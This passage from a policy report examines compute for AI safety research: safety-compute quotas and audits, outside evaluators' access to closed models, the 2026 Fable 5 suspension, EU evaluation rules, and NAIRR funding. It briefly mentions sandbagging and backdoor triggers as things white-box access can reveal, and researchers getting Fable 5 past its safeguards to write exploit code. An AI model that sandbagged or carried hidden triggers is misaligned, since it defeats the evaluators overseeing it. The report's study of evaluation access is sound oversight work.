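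These percentages are calculated from assumed risks and are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The AI Futures Project chose the 75% figure "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, and uses that assumption to set how productive safety research is. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Total danger falls by about half in both cases.

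If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model assumes, devoting a constant 14.5% of compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9% to 96.8%. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether more compute would make AI much safer, because the result depends on the productivity assumed. The case for spending early depends less on the exact figures, though it could fail if safety research became much more productive as models improved.

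### Telling safety and capability research apart

Any quota requires someone to decide which work counts as safety research. A method for getting strong models to learn from weak supervisors may help people control those models and also make them better at maths. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Capability research can also help safety. Wen and colleagues' nine agents, for example, needed a capable model to find their methods. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture. Companies also know much more about their own work than a regulator does.

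Mislabelled research is a much bigger problem for a quota meant to slow AI down than for one that only adds safety work. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research. Under its minimums, that would double the effective capability share from 5% to 10%. By Gan's square-root formula, capability research would then run at 45% of the pace it would have with a 50% share, instead of 32%. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute also advances capability but keeps the capability share at 50%, the probability of catastrophe rises only from 58.1% to 58.7%.

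The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from research done with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, rather than judge what kind of research it was.

However, publication may lead companies to keep their best models and production code out of safety experiments for fear of revealing secrets, which would make the results less relevant to the models that matter most. Some safety work is also dangerous to publish, such as a full record of a successful cyberattack. The group would allow exceptions for details like a model's architecture and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. But the more exceptions there are, the more auditors would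 again have to judge the research itself.

### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor with good access could count chips and the hours they run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of every job it runs, listing the GPU-hours, chip type, model and user. The auditor could check the total GPU-hours against the company's chips and cloud bills, and the share used by customers against what they paid.

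The type of chip matters because a company could give its safety team older chips. If the team got 20% of the GPU-hours, all on H100s at $3.28 an hour, and everything else ran on B200s at $6.75 an hour, the team would receive only 11% of the compute by value.

Customer use is hard to check because a company could pay another firm to generate training data with its models, record this as customer use, and then train on the data. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would rely partly on whistleblowers to catch violations. Cloud providers can tell training from inference, but they can't identify safety research this way because it uses both.

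Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their system would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would be larger than the AI Futures Project's 5% starting minimum, though it would matter less for a 25% minimum.

Even perfect records would not show whether the safety research was any good. A company could meet its quota by running enormous experiments and learning nothing from them. An auditor also could not easily tell whether researchers had passed on what they learned to colleagues who build more capable models.

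Companies don't yet keep the records needed to audit how much compute they use for safety. Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its registration statement. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to let independent auditors assess their controls, but Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

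Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures that include how it divides its compute, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. These groups will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than how OpenAI divides its compute.

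Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Records of how a company uses its chips could be just as sensitive, because they would show competitors which research it considers worthwhile.

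## Why can outside researchers not simply rent their own computers?

Researchers can rent H100s, but cloud providers don't offer the weights of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 to run on them. To study these models, researchers have to send requests to machines that the developer controls, and the developer decides which version they can use, what they can see and when their access ends.

### What open-weight models allow

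A researcher who has downloaded a model can read its activations, retrain it, remove its safeguards and keep the same version for years. She needs nobody's permission, and no company sees her prompts. Much of what is known about looking for hidden behaviour comes from research done this way. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that methods using a model's internals have proved most useful on open models. As of January, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model.

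The largest open-weight models still need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters alone takes at least 13 H100s. Two eight-chip servers would be enough, at a cost of about $8,800 a week at the September price. Retraining every parameter takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also have to store a correction for each one and a running record of earlier corrections. That comes to 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 H100s at about $15,700 a day. Most academics avoid this by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged.

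In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every T months, the longest tasks a model L months behind can handle are shorter by a factor of 2^(L/T). For a six-month lag, that factor is about 2.8 with the four-month doubling time used earlier for cyber tasks, and 5.3 with the two-and-a-half-month figure for larger token budgets. A group limited to open models would therefore tend to find a dangerous ability after the closed models already had it.

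The lag is often tolerable for research on methods. A researcher who wants to know whether a type of training survives an attack can learn a lot from an older open model. But she can't use that model to check a company's claim about a particular closed model, which has its own training data and safeguards, and possibly its own hidden faults.

### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Employees of a frontier company can use models that the company has not released and may never release. Even models that go on sale have usually been running inside the company first. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, then by the same formula, a three-month delay would mean that employees' models could handle cyber tasks 1.7 times as long as customers' models could.

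Safeguards make the released model less useful for some research. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that are probably harmless in order to be more certain of catching the harmful ones. Some safety researchers complained that summer that the safeguards interfered with ordinary work, including experiments on how to control AI agents.

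Blocked requests can also distort measurements. When the classifiers stop a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator whose software ignored the notice would attribute the older model's answers to Fable 5, and probably conclude that Fable 5 was weaker than it is.

Price and rate limits hold back long projects more than short ones, since a thousand long attempts could take over two months on OpenAI's lowest paid tier. Outsiders also lack tools for retraining closed models. Where the developer sells retraining as a service, it may filter the training examples, so an evaluator can't test whether a little training on dangerous material would bring out an ability the model seemed to lack.

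Which obstacle is worst depends on the work. Researchers studying a model need access to its internals, a version without safeguards and a way to retrain it. Those using a model as a research assistant mostly need quick access to the newest model, with few refusals and enough tokens.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Governments can also block access to a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'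 nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The administration feared that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, says the government's letter gave no details of the threat. The company said it supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process based on technical facts.

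Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get by downloading a model. The results come from the company with the most to lose from the ban, though Anthropic also reports that the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

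The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, which Anthropic described as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

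The US government was responsible for the 18-day shutdown, while Anthropic itself had chosen to keep Mythos 5 from the public. Neither was choosing partners for safety research, and even a university group with excellent security would have been outside a programme meant for organisations that defend important systems. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

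Limits based on nationality are awkward for research because many university groups employ people from several countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A British team halfway through a study of Fable 5 would have had to stop, however many chips it owned, while a team studying an open-weight model could have continued.

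### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the level before it, so that evaluators, companies and regulators can say exactly what kind of access they mean.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the company discloses | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it before release, read its reasoning, switch off safety filters, and use earlier versions and one without refusal training | System prompt, topics in the training data, a summary of internal tests, and how the safeguards perform | Basic assurance that it has no obvious dangers |
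| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain it on any data, change how it picks tokens, and see token probabilities and filter scores | Settings, tool configurations and detailed test methods | A more reliable upper limit on its abilities, and a harder test of its safeguards |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and change its activations, see its gradients, retrain it towards any goal, and test the filters separately | Full internal test reports, the make-up of the training data, and filter thresholds | The most accurate estimate of risk, including hidden behaviour |

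Gradients show how a small change in each parameter would change the model's output. With AL3, evaluators can search more effectively for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They are also more likely to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. An evaluator with AL1 could send millions of prompts and never find the trigger.

Better access can also save compute. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a particular answer with n tokens is

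P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of that token given the ones before it. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-token answer 1% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the text needs about 9,900 samples to measure that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. One who sees the probabilities can read it off a single query. The saving is smaller for long answers, which a model can phrase in countless ways, and for models that reason first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning that the model happened to write.

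AL1 might be enough for a minor update, and AL2 for a model much more capable than the last. Charnock and colleagues would reserve AL3 mainly for the largest jumps in ability, or for cases where the release decision depends on the result. They think companies could offer AL2 now. That seems reasonable, since companies have already given outsiders several parts of AL2 access. OpenAI, for example, has let some outsiders retrain a model on their own data and see token probabilities.

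Deeper access is of little use without enough time. Charnock and colleagues allow at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. But Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra this November. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

Even at AL3, the weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through an API or on the company's premises, in which case the developer still supplies the computers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, uses the same three levels but defines the third as full access to the weights. Evaluators could use rented chips only if they could take a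 copy of the weights away.

### What EU rules require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. It doesn't require the testers to be outsiders. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Neither article gives a university or nonprofit a right to test a model on its own initiative.

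The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, though they are free to show this in other ways, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", in the words that Hurel and colleagues quote. Charnock and colleagues set out the main terms:

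- Evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.
- Where appropriate, they should receive the model's specification, system prompt, training data and past test results.
- For monitoring after release, companies should provide the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code also calls for compute budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and Measure 3.5 calls for free access for monitoring after release. A signatory that gave evaluators access to a model but left them to pay for every token would not meet these terms.

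But the Code does not specify an amount of compute. A company could consider 2.5 million tokens per attempt adequate, while an evaluator who had seen AISI's capability curves would ask for at least 50 million. "Appropriate" access is also vague, since it can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their interpretation, based on what companies have made public. Companies may also skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

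Anthropic had to obey the June order everywhere, so for 18 days a European evaluator could not have used Fable 5, regardless of what Anthropic had promised under the Code.

### Why companies hold back

Companies worry that outsiders will leak a model, reveal how it works or misuse it. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, sort the dangers into seven kinds: theft of the model, copying of the methods behind it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after it should have ended.

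Their closest example to an evaluation gone wrong is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the whole model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Their other cases involve employees, contractors, customers or software suppliers. For instance, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on the answers OpenAI's models gave to a huge number of queries. Any customer can send queries, so keeping evaluators out would do little to prevent this.

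Grey-box access does reveal some trade secrets. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a fixed table of numbers, W, to get a score for each token it could write next:

scores = W × h

Every set of scores is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. Someone who collects more than d sets can calculate how many are independent, which normally gives d, a measure of the model's width. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to uncover part of a commercial model in 2024. Companies can make this harder by returning the probabilities of only a few tokens.

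The risk of misuse begins at AL1, which includes a version of the model trained without refusals. A dishonest evaluator, or someone who stole an evaluator's password, could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

Banks and drug companies let outside inspectors see sensitive material, and Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing their precautions: accounts that expire, logs of everything an evaluator does, supervised rooms for reading documents, and confidentiality agreements. These take staff time, which is a real burden in the weeks before a release. Google supported Hurel and colleagues' project, and people from frontier companies took part in the workshops, so the companies had a full chance to raise their concerns. The project's paper still argues against blanket restrictions and for matching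 the precautions to each kind of access.

### Credits, fellowships and early access

Companies give outsiders free use of their models, mostly in small amounts. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year. That would pay for about a tenth of a PaperBench evaluation of o1, or roughly six runs on Zero Energy at the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has a similar program for safety researchers.

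Fellowships provide more. For groups starting in 2026, Anthropic advertised four months of funding at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute, enough to rent six H100s around the clock. Anthropic staff supervise the fellows, and projects must fit the company's research priorities. Fellows mainly use open-weight models and public APIs, so the programme does little to close the gap in model access.

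The largest offers have gone to cybersecurity and government. In April, Anthropic promised Project Glasswing's participants up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview. When the June order ended, it promised government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised them help from its technical staff with testing and "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". Anthropic didn't say how much compute it would provide, and the pledge doesn't extend to universities or nonprofits. It opened a programme on the website HackerOne for other security researchers to report ways of getting past Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

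### Can an evaluator be independent of its supplier?

An evaluator who relies on free tokens has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides them. METR limits this dependence by refusing payment. For its autumn assessment of Anthropic, it took no money but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

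A donor could have paid for those tokens but not for the interviews or the internal data, so METR depended on Anthropic far more for permission than for compute.

METR could not publish what Anthropic redacted, but it could say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is better than redacting without telling readers, but they still have to trust METR's judgement, particularly since METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

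Researchers can disagree about what the published numbers show. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. An outsider who wants to choose between 1.4 and 1.9 can't see most of the evidence METR found most useful.

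METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, after reading a private version of the August edition, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

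The private version also changed what the public learned. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private report put the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a point nobody could have made from the public version alone.

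Other problems would remain even if evaluators paid for all their tokens. A company that runs the model can record the test questions, and could use them in training unless an agreement forbids it. Evaluators also have to trust the company to give them the version it will release. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer that neither side can secretly inspect or alter, could help with both problems. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must first become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate.

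Outsiders can't tell whether companies refuse critics more often than other evaluators, because companies don't publish a list of those they have turned away. It is reassuring when evaluators publish criticism and keep their access, but those are the cases the public hears about.

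## What has the United States done to give researchers compute?

Researchers who don't want to depend on an AI company for compute can apply to the US government, mainly through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which has supplied about 900 research teams and educators since January 2024. NAIRR offers time on machines at universities and national laboratories, along with computing and credits that companies donate, but owns no computers itself. Congress has not given it a permanent legal basis or the budget its planners requested.

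### A $2.6 billion plan and a smaller pilot

The NAIRR Task Force set out the original design in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), a plan that Congress had requested. The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. According to FedScoop, the main costs are $750 million every two years to keep the computers, data and software up to date, and $55 million to $65 million a year for operations. Over six years, these add up to between $2.58 billion and $2.64 billion.

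Even under this plan, outside organisations would have owned most of the machines, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023). Government agencies would have allocated part of the computing time. Researchers would have applied for the rest through peer review, with one track for small first projects and another for large ones.

The task force told Congress that NAIRR could start operating within 21 months if it got enough money, Federal News Network reported. Congress did not fund the plan. President Biden ordered a pilot in 2023, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research in computer science, started it in January 2024 with existing machines. President Trump later revoked the order, but NSF kept the pilot running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill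 to codify federal AI resource*.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worked out how much compute the pilot had at the start. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* puts the capacity of the first six systems at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 5,000 H100s. That figure is misleading on its own, because other scientists were already using these machines and NAIRR projects got only a slice of their time. CSET estimates the time granted by mid-2024 at 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. By CSET's conversion, one H100 performs about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so

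3.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.7 × 10¹⁸ = about 1.2 million H100-hours

Five thousand H100s could supply that much compute in ten days, and renting them for that long would cost about $3.9 million at the September 2026 price. CSET left out 750,000 hours that weren't tied to a particular machine, so the true figure is somewhat higher. But 87.5% of the capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which its owners planned to shut down in October 2024.

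### Who supplies the machines now

The pilot has replaced Summit with newer chips. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100s or similar chips, the largest system being at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF also allocates time on some of these machines through an older programme. If NAIRR projects had all the chips to themselves for a year, they would get 11.9 million GPU-hours, ten times what CSET counted in 2024.

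Companies supply the rest. In January 2026, researchers could request cloud computing from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, and access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dahan and colleagues marked the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause" but gave no reason.

In July 2025 Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs, promised researchers one million hours on H100s, Brooks (2025) reports. It is one of the few gifts with a published size. The hours are worth about $3.3 million at the September price, and they come close to all the time CSET counted on the first six systems. Split evenly among 900 teams, they would give each about 1,100 hours, roughly what the safety experiment at the start of this report needed for its 24 fine-tuning runs. One team repeating *Alignment Pretraining*, with four models at 20,000 hours each, would use 8% of the gift.

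### Applying for time

Applicants write up to three pages. Dahan and colleagues stress that this is a request for resources, and that reviewers want to see how applicants calculated the number of GPU-hours. The project must involve AI, finish within 12 months and make its results public. Everyone on the team must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but foreign citizens can use most of the machines.

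NAIRR reviews proposals in batches about once a month, and at least two reviewers read each one. They judge whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start, whether it needs NAIRR's machines and whether the topic fits the programme's focus areas. A committee with a representative from every provider, including the companies, then matches the successful projects with machines. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the other providers.

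NAIRR applicants get an answer within three months, and setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. A newer option for small start-up projects has a two-week review and provides one resource for up to three months. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so even the faster option would be too slow for such a test unless the evaluator already had an allocation. NAIRR is much better suited to research on methods, which a wait of a few months rarely ruins.

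### How much goes to safety?

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects prioritised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". Its examples included testing and evaluating AI systems, making models easier to interpret, defending them against attacks and checking that they meet safety guarantees. Projects on health, the environment or education could also get computing time, but were a second priority.

By January 2026 the order of priorities had changed. Dahan and colleagues list six focus areas, one of which covers interpretability, security and trust along with AI methods for scientific discovery. The others include automating research, combining AI with simulations and training students. Safety researchers can still apply, and the suggested uses include benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust". But reviewers score proposals on how well they fit the focus areas, so a safety project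 no longer has an advantage over one that uses AI to look for new materials.

Some of the projects are clearly relevant to AI safety. The first 35, announced in May 2024, included work on AI safety and on detecting deepfakes, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes how doctoral students at the University of Utah tested whether compressed language models, which take less compute to run, are still reliable and trustworthy. Deepti Ghadiyaram of Boston University leads a project on interpreting models that handle both images and text. IBM supports this project and others through the AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*.

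There doesn't seem to be a published figure for safety's share. In its September 2026 announcement, NSF counts over 800 research projects and over 25 private partners, but gives no total for computing time and no breakdown by subject. Somebody could estimate the share from the title and abstract that the pilot posts for every project, and CSET used the public list to add up the hours in 2024. The estimate would depend a good deal on what counts as safety research. The Utah study, for example, measures trustworthiness, but its purpose is to help smaller organisations use AI.

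### What the Operations Center can and cannot do

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million NSF award to set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The Texas Advanced Computing Center is its partner.

None of this money will buy computers for researchers. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars the centre from buying or operating the hardware that research projects run on, though the centre may run supporting equipment. The centre also may not use the award for its own research or for competitions to choose which machines join NAIRR. NSF and the other providers therefore still decide how much compute there is.

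The centre's job is to make the existing compute easier to use. It will build a single website for applications, train and support users, and deal with the providers. It must also set up a forum in which users elect their own chair and board. Separate teams that NSF already funds will keep handling applications for now. The centre has a year to propose how to take over their work and two years to complete the handover, after which NSF will review its performance.

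The award comes to $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for operations. This comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, since those other teams have their own funding. The bigger gap is in resources, for which the task force wanted $750 million every two years and the award has no equivalent.

Use of the pilot has still grown quickly. The pilot had reached over 400 teams and educators after 18 months and about 900 after two and a half years, so the average number joining each month rose from about 22 to about 40. Without a total for computing time, it is impossible to say whether the average team now gets more compute or less.

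### NAIRR still has no law of its own

NAIRR exists because NSF chooses to run it, but the CREATE AI Act would make it permanent. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in July 2023, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) shows that the committee passed the House version in September 2024, but it never became law.

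Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, tried again in March 2025. The committee approved their bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists that vote as the latest action. A Senate version from 29 April 2026 is still in committee, according to BillTrack50's *US S4441* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they are not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

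Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also included NAIRR in a broader draft law. As the title of Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) indicates, that draft would override state AI laws. Nobody on the committee opposed the NAIRR measure, but the draft ties it to preemption, one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

Passing the CREATE AI Act would not settle how NAIRR is funded. The Computing Research Association's (CRA) *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) points out that the House bill sets no funding level and lets NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies. The bill's sponsors see this as a way to succeed "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". CRA warns that if Congress provided no money, NSF would have to take it from other programmes, and that donations would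 be unlikely to fill the gap. It also asks whether running NAIRR on those terms would be wise.

Almost everything therefore depends on NSF's yearly budget and priorities, including the Operations Center's own funding. Those priorities can change quickly. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that NSF began cancelling grants in bulk in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection, which had been one of the prominent topics of NAIRR's first round less than a year earlier.

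### Regional hubs and the Genesis Mission

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of regional hubs to expand access to compute. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) sets out typical awards of $4 million to $12 million per hub over five years for coordination, technical staff and training. The universities, states, companies and charities that form each hub must pay for all the computers and cloud services themselves. The first proposals were due on 4 November, so the hubs have not yet added any capacity.

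In November 2025, President Trump announced the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it and chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. That sum is nearly twice the six-year budget the NAIRR task force requested. Earlier funding went to AI models, robotics and automated laboratories, GovCon Wire reports. The Department of Energy (2026) also plans new supercomputers with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle.

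Neither programme was designed for safety research or for testing frontier models. A hub could still give time to a safety group at one of its universities, and a Genesis project might study the reliability of its own models. Genesis may also influence NAIRR. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, told Bruch that the Operations Center is specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission.

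| Programme | Federal money | Who provides the computers | Place of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million over five years | Federally funded centres and company donors | "Interpretability, security and trust" is one of four goals |
| Regional hubs | About $100 million | Universities, states, companies and charities | Eligible at best; the aim is AI for science |
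| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion committed | Energy Department laboratories, with company partners | Incidental; the aim is AI for science |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | No public breakdown in the budget figures | Testing AI models is its main job |

### What the government's own testers can afford

Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is not much more than the Operations Center's $7 million, and it has to cover salaries as well as compute.

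The programme described earlier in this report, with thousand-attempt tests on six models a year in five areas of risk, would cost about $1.6 million with discounts for repeated text. CAISI could afford that, but not the $12.5 million the programme would cost at full token prices, which is more than its whole budget. It also needs a few chips of its own to test open-weight models. Two servers with eight H100s each are enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters, and renting them costs about $460,000 a year. The compute that Anthropic promised its government partners in the summer may cover some of the tokens.

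In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. The committee also gave the centre more duties, including tracking how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, called $20 million a year insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

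The draft by Obernolte and Trahan might help with equipment. Nextgov reports that under the draft, the leaders of the Energy Department, NSF and the part of the Commerce Department that includes CAISI would coordinate testbeds, facilities for trying out AI systems. The testbeds would prioritize security threats such as autonomous hacking and chemical or biological weapons. If this arrangement gave CAISI regular time on the Energy Department's supercomputers, CAISI could run large open-weight models without renting chips.

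### California and New York

Two states have gone further than the federal government in seeking to own computing clusters themselves. California's SB 53, the 2025 law best known for its safety rules for frontier developers, also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The law calls for a consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. But that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and much work would remain after the report before researchers could use the cluster.

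New York's Empire AI already has a working machine. The state and private donors have put up more than $400 million since 2024, and a group of universities and research institutes shares a computing centre in Buffalo. Empire AI supports public-good AI research of all kinds, so safety researchers at its member institutions compete for computing time with colleagues in medicine and climate science.

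### Do the donors gain too much?

In 2021, while the task force was working on its plan, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups critical of large technology companies, argued that a national resource built on commercial clouds would entrench the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. They said students would learn on those companies' tools and universities would come to rely on them.

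The pilot gives this argument some support. UIDP, a group that promotes cooperation between universities and industry, tells companies that contributing to NAIRR can bring them visibility and new partners. Microsoft offers its larger clusters of A100s to selected projects in AI for science, so a donor's interests can affect which subjects get the best equipment. OpenAI, Google and IBM endorsed the 2023 version of the CREATE AI Act, but this is weak evidence of self-interest because the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit, also endorsed it.

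A safety researcher who plans to look for faults in a company's model may not want the company to read her proposal first, or to sit on the committee that matches projects with machines. She can keep her plans from the companies by asking only for government-funded machines. But those machines don't hold the weights of closed models, so she has to find her own funding for API credits. Using only government-funded machines therefore works well for research on open-weight models but poorly for tests of the most capable models.

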